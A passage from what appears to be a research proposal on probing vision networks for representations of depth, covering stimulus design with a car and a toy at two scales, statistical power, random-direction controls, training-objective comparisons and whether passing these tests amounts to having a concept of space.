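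The picture doesn't change during the intervention, so its background can't explain a change of label. But backgrounds in the probe's training pictures can affect the direction that the experimenter edits. If near objects in those pictures usually have blurred surroundings, the "depth" direction will partly encode blur. Editing that direction might then produce the label "toy" because toys usually appear in front of blurred backgrounds. The experimenter should therefore train the probe on renderings of plain solids whose size, surroundings and materials are unrelated to their distance.

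The pictures for the preliminary check need similar care:

- The car and the toy are the same computer model at two scales, with the same materials, so their surface detail is identical.
- A simulated pinhole camera keeps everything sharp, and sunlight without fog prevents brightness or haze from revealing the distance.
- Every picture contains both a distant road and a nearby platform, side by side, and the object stands on one of them. Mirrored copies balance left and right.
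- Both surfaces use the same set of coarse and fine patterns, so the material doesn't give away the answer.

Placing the camera 1.5 m above the road and 3 cm above the platform also makes the object appear at the same height in both pictures, with its wheels 1.5/45 = 0.03/0.9 = 0.033 radian below the horizon. The object then looks the same in both, and only its relation to the surroundings indicates how far away it is.

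### Sample size and choice of networks

The preliminary check uses 1,000 balanced pairs of pictures, one with the car and one with the toy. The classifier gets a pair right if the toy picture has the higher "toy" score relative to "car". Guessing would be right half the time, with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5/1,000) = 0.0158

or about 1.6 percentage points. About 95% of guessing networks would score between 46.9% and 53.1%. A network with a true accuracy of 54.4% would have about an 80% chance of scoring outside that range.

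This assumes the pairs are independent. If the experimenter makes five pairs from each of 200 car models, and results for the same model correlate at 0.2, the 1,000 pairs carry as much information as about 556 independent ones. The standard error then rises to 2.1 points.

The experimenter should compare the depth direction with many random ones, say 199, because a single random shift may by luck raise the "toy" score in nearly every picture. Testing more pictures doesn't solve this problem. If the depth direction changes the labels as predicted more than any of the 199 does, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 200. With ten random directions, as Sanghavi used, it would be 1 in 11.

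The networks should have the same design and learn from the same images, so that only the training objective differs. El Banani and colleagues used networks that others had trained, partly because much of the training data is private. The proposed experiment uses four versions of one vision transformer: one trained on category labels, one on images alone, one on depth, and one left untrained. A depth-estimation network could supply approximate depths for the photographs. Each version needs several copies with different random starting weights, since a result might otherwise be peculiar to one copy. For the third test, the networks that didn't learn from labels also need a trained readout for categories.

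Each hypothesis could then fail in a recognisable way:

- Picture cues only would become hard to defend if the estimates for people and the floor underfoot agreed in Ames rooms but differed for hanging figures, and if the readouts from the network beat the position-only control on new solids.
- A surface map would be unlikely if the person and floor estimates disagreed in the classifier but agreed in the network trained on depth. If a single readout worked from every angle, the surface-map hypothesis would claim too little.
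- The solid-shape hypothesis would fail if the single readout worked no better than the control. It would also fail if the classifier could tell toys from cars by distance in the preliminary check, but its labels responded no more to depth shifts than to control shifts at any layer.

If the classifier does no better than chance in the preliminary check, we can't learn much from the third test about how it represents space. The test would show that distance doesn't affect this choice of label, but the network might still have a good surface map that it uses for something else.

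### Would passing the tests amount to having a concept?

One could object that a concept of space involves much more than these three tests measure. Someone who has it knows that walking round a house brings its back into view and that two solid things can't be in the same place, and can apply this knowledge to a town they have never visited. A classifier might pass the tests without being able to do any of this. Some would add that having a concept requires conscious understanding, which no measurement of depth could establish.

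Räz uses a less demanding account of concepts, on which they are abilities and don't require consciousness. He distinguishes a concept's extension, the things it applies to, from its meaning, which includes its relations to other concepts. The meaning of "cat", for example, includes being an animal and usually having four legs and fur. A depth probe that works on many pictures tests something like the extension. By this standard, the objection is right that a good probe score leaves much of the meaning untested.

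With the ladder of claims, we don't have to decide how much the word "concept" requires. People who disagree about the word can still agree on whether depth is readable, whether it forms a surface map, whether the description stays the same across viewpoints and whether it affects the label. Anyone who thinks a concept requires more can add another claim and a test for it. This approach doesn't give a simple yes or no to the original question, but some of the tests check more than a concept's extension. The switching points in the toy-car experiment depend on a relation between distance, apparent size and category, and we wouldn't expect a network that had learned only which pictures count as "near" to follow that relation.
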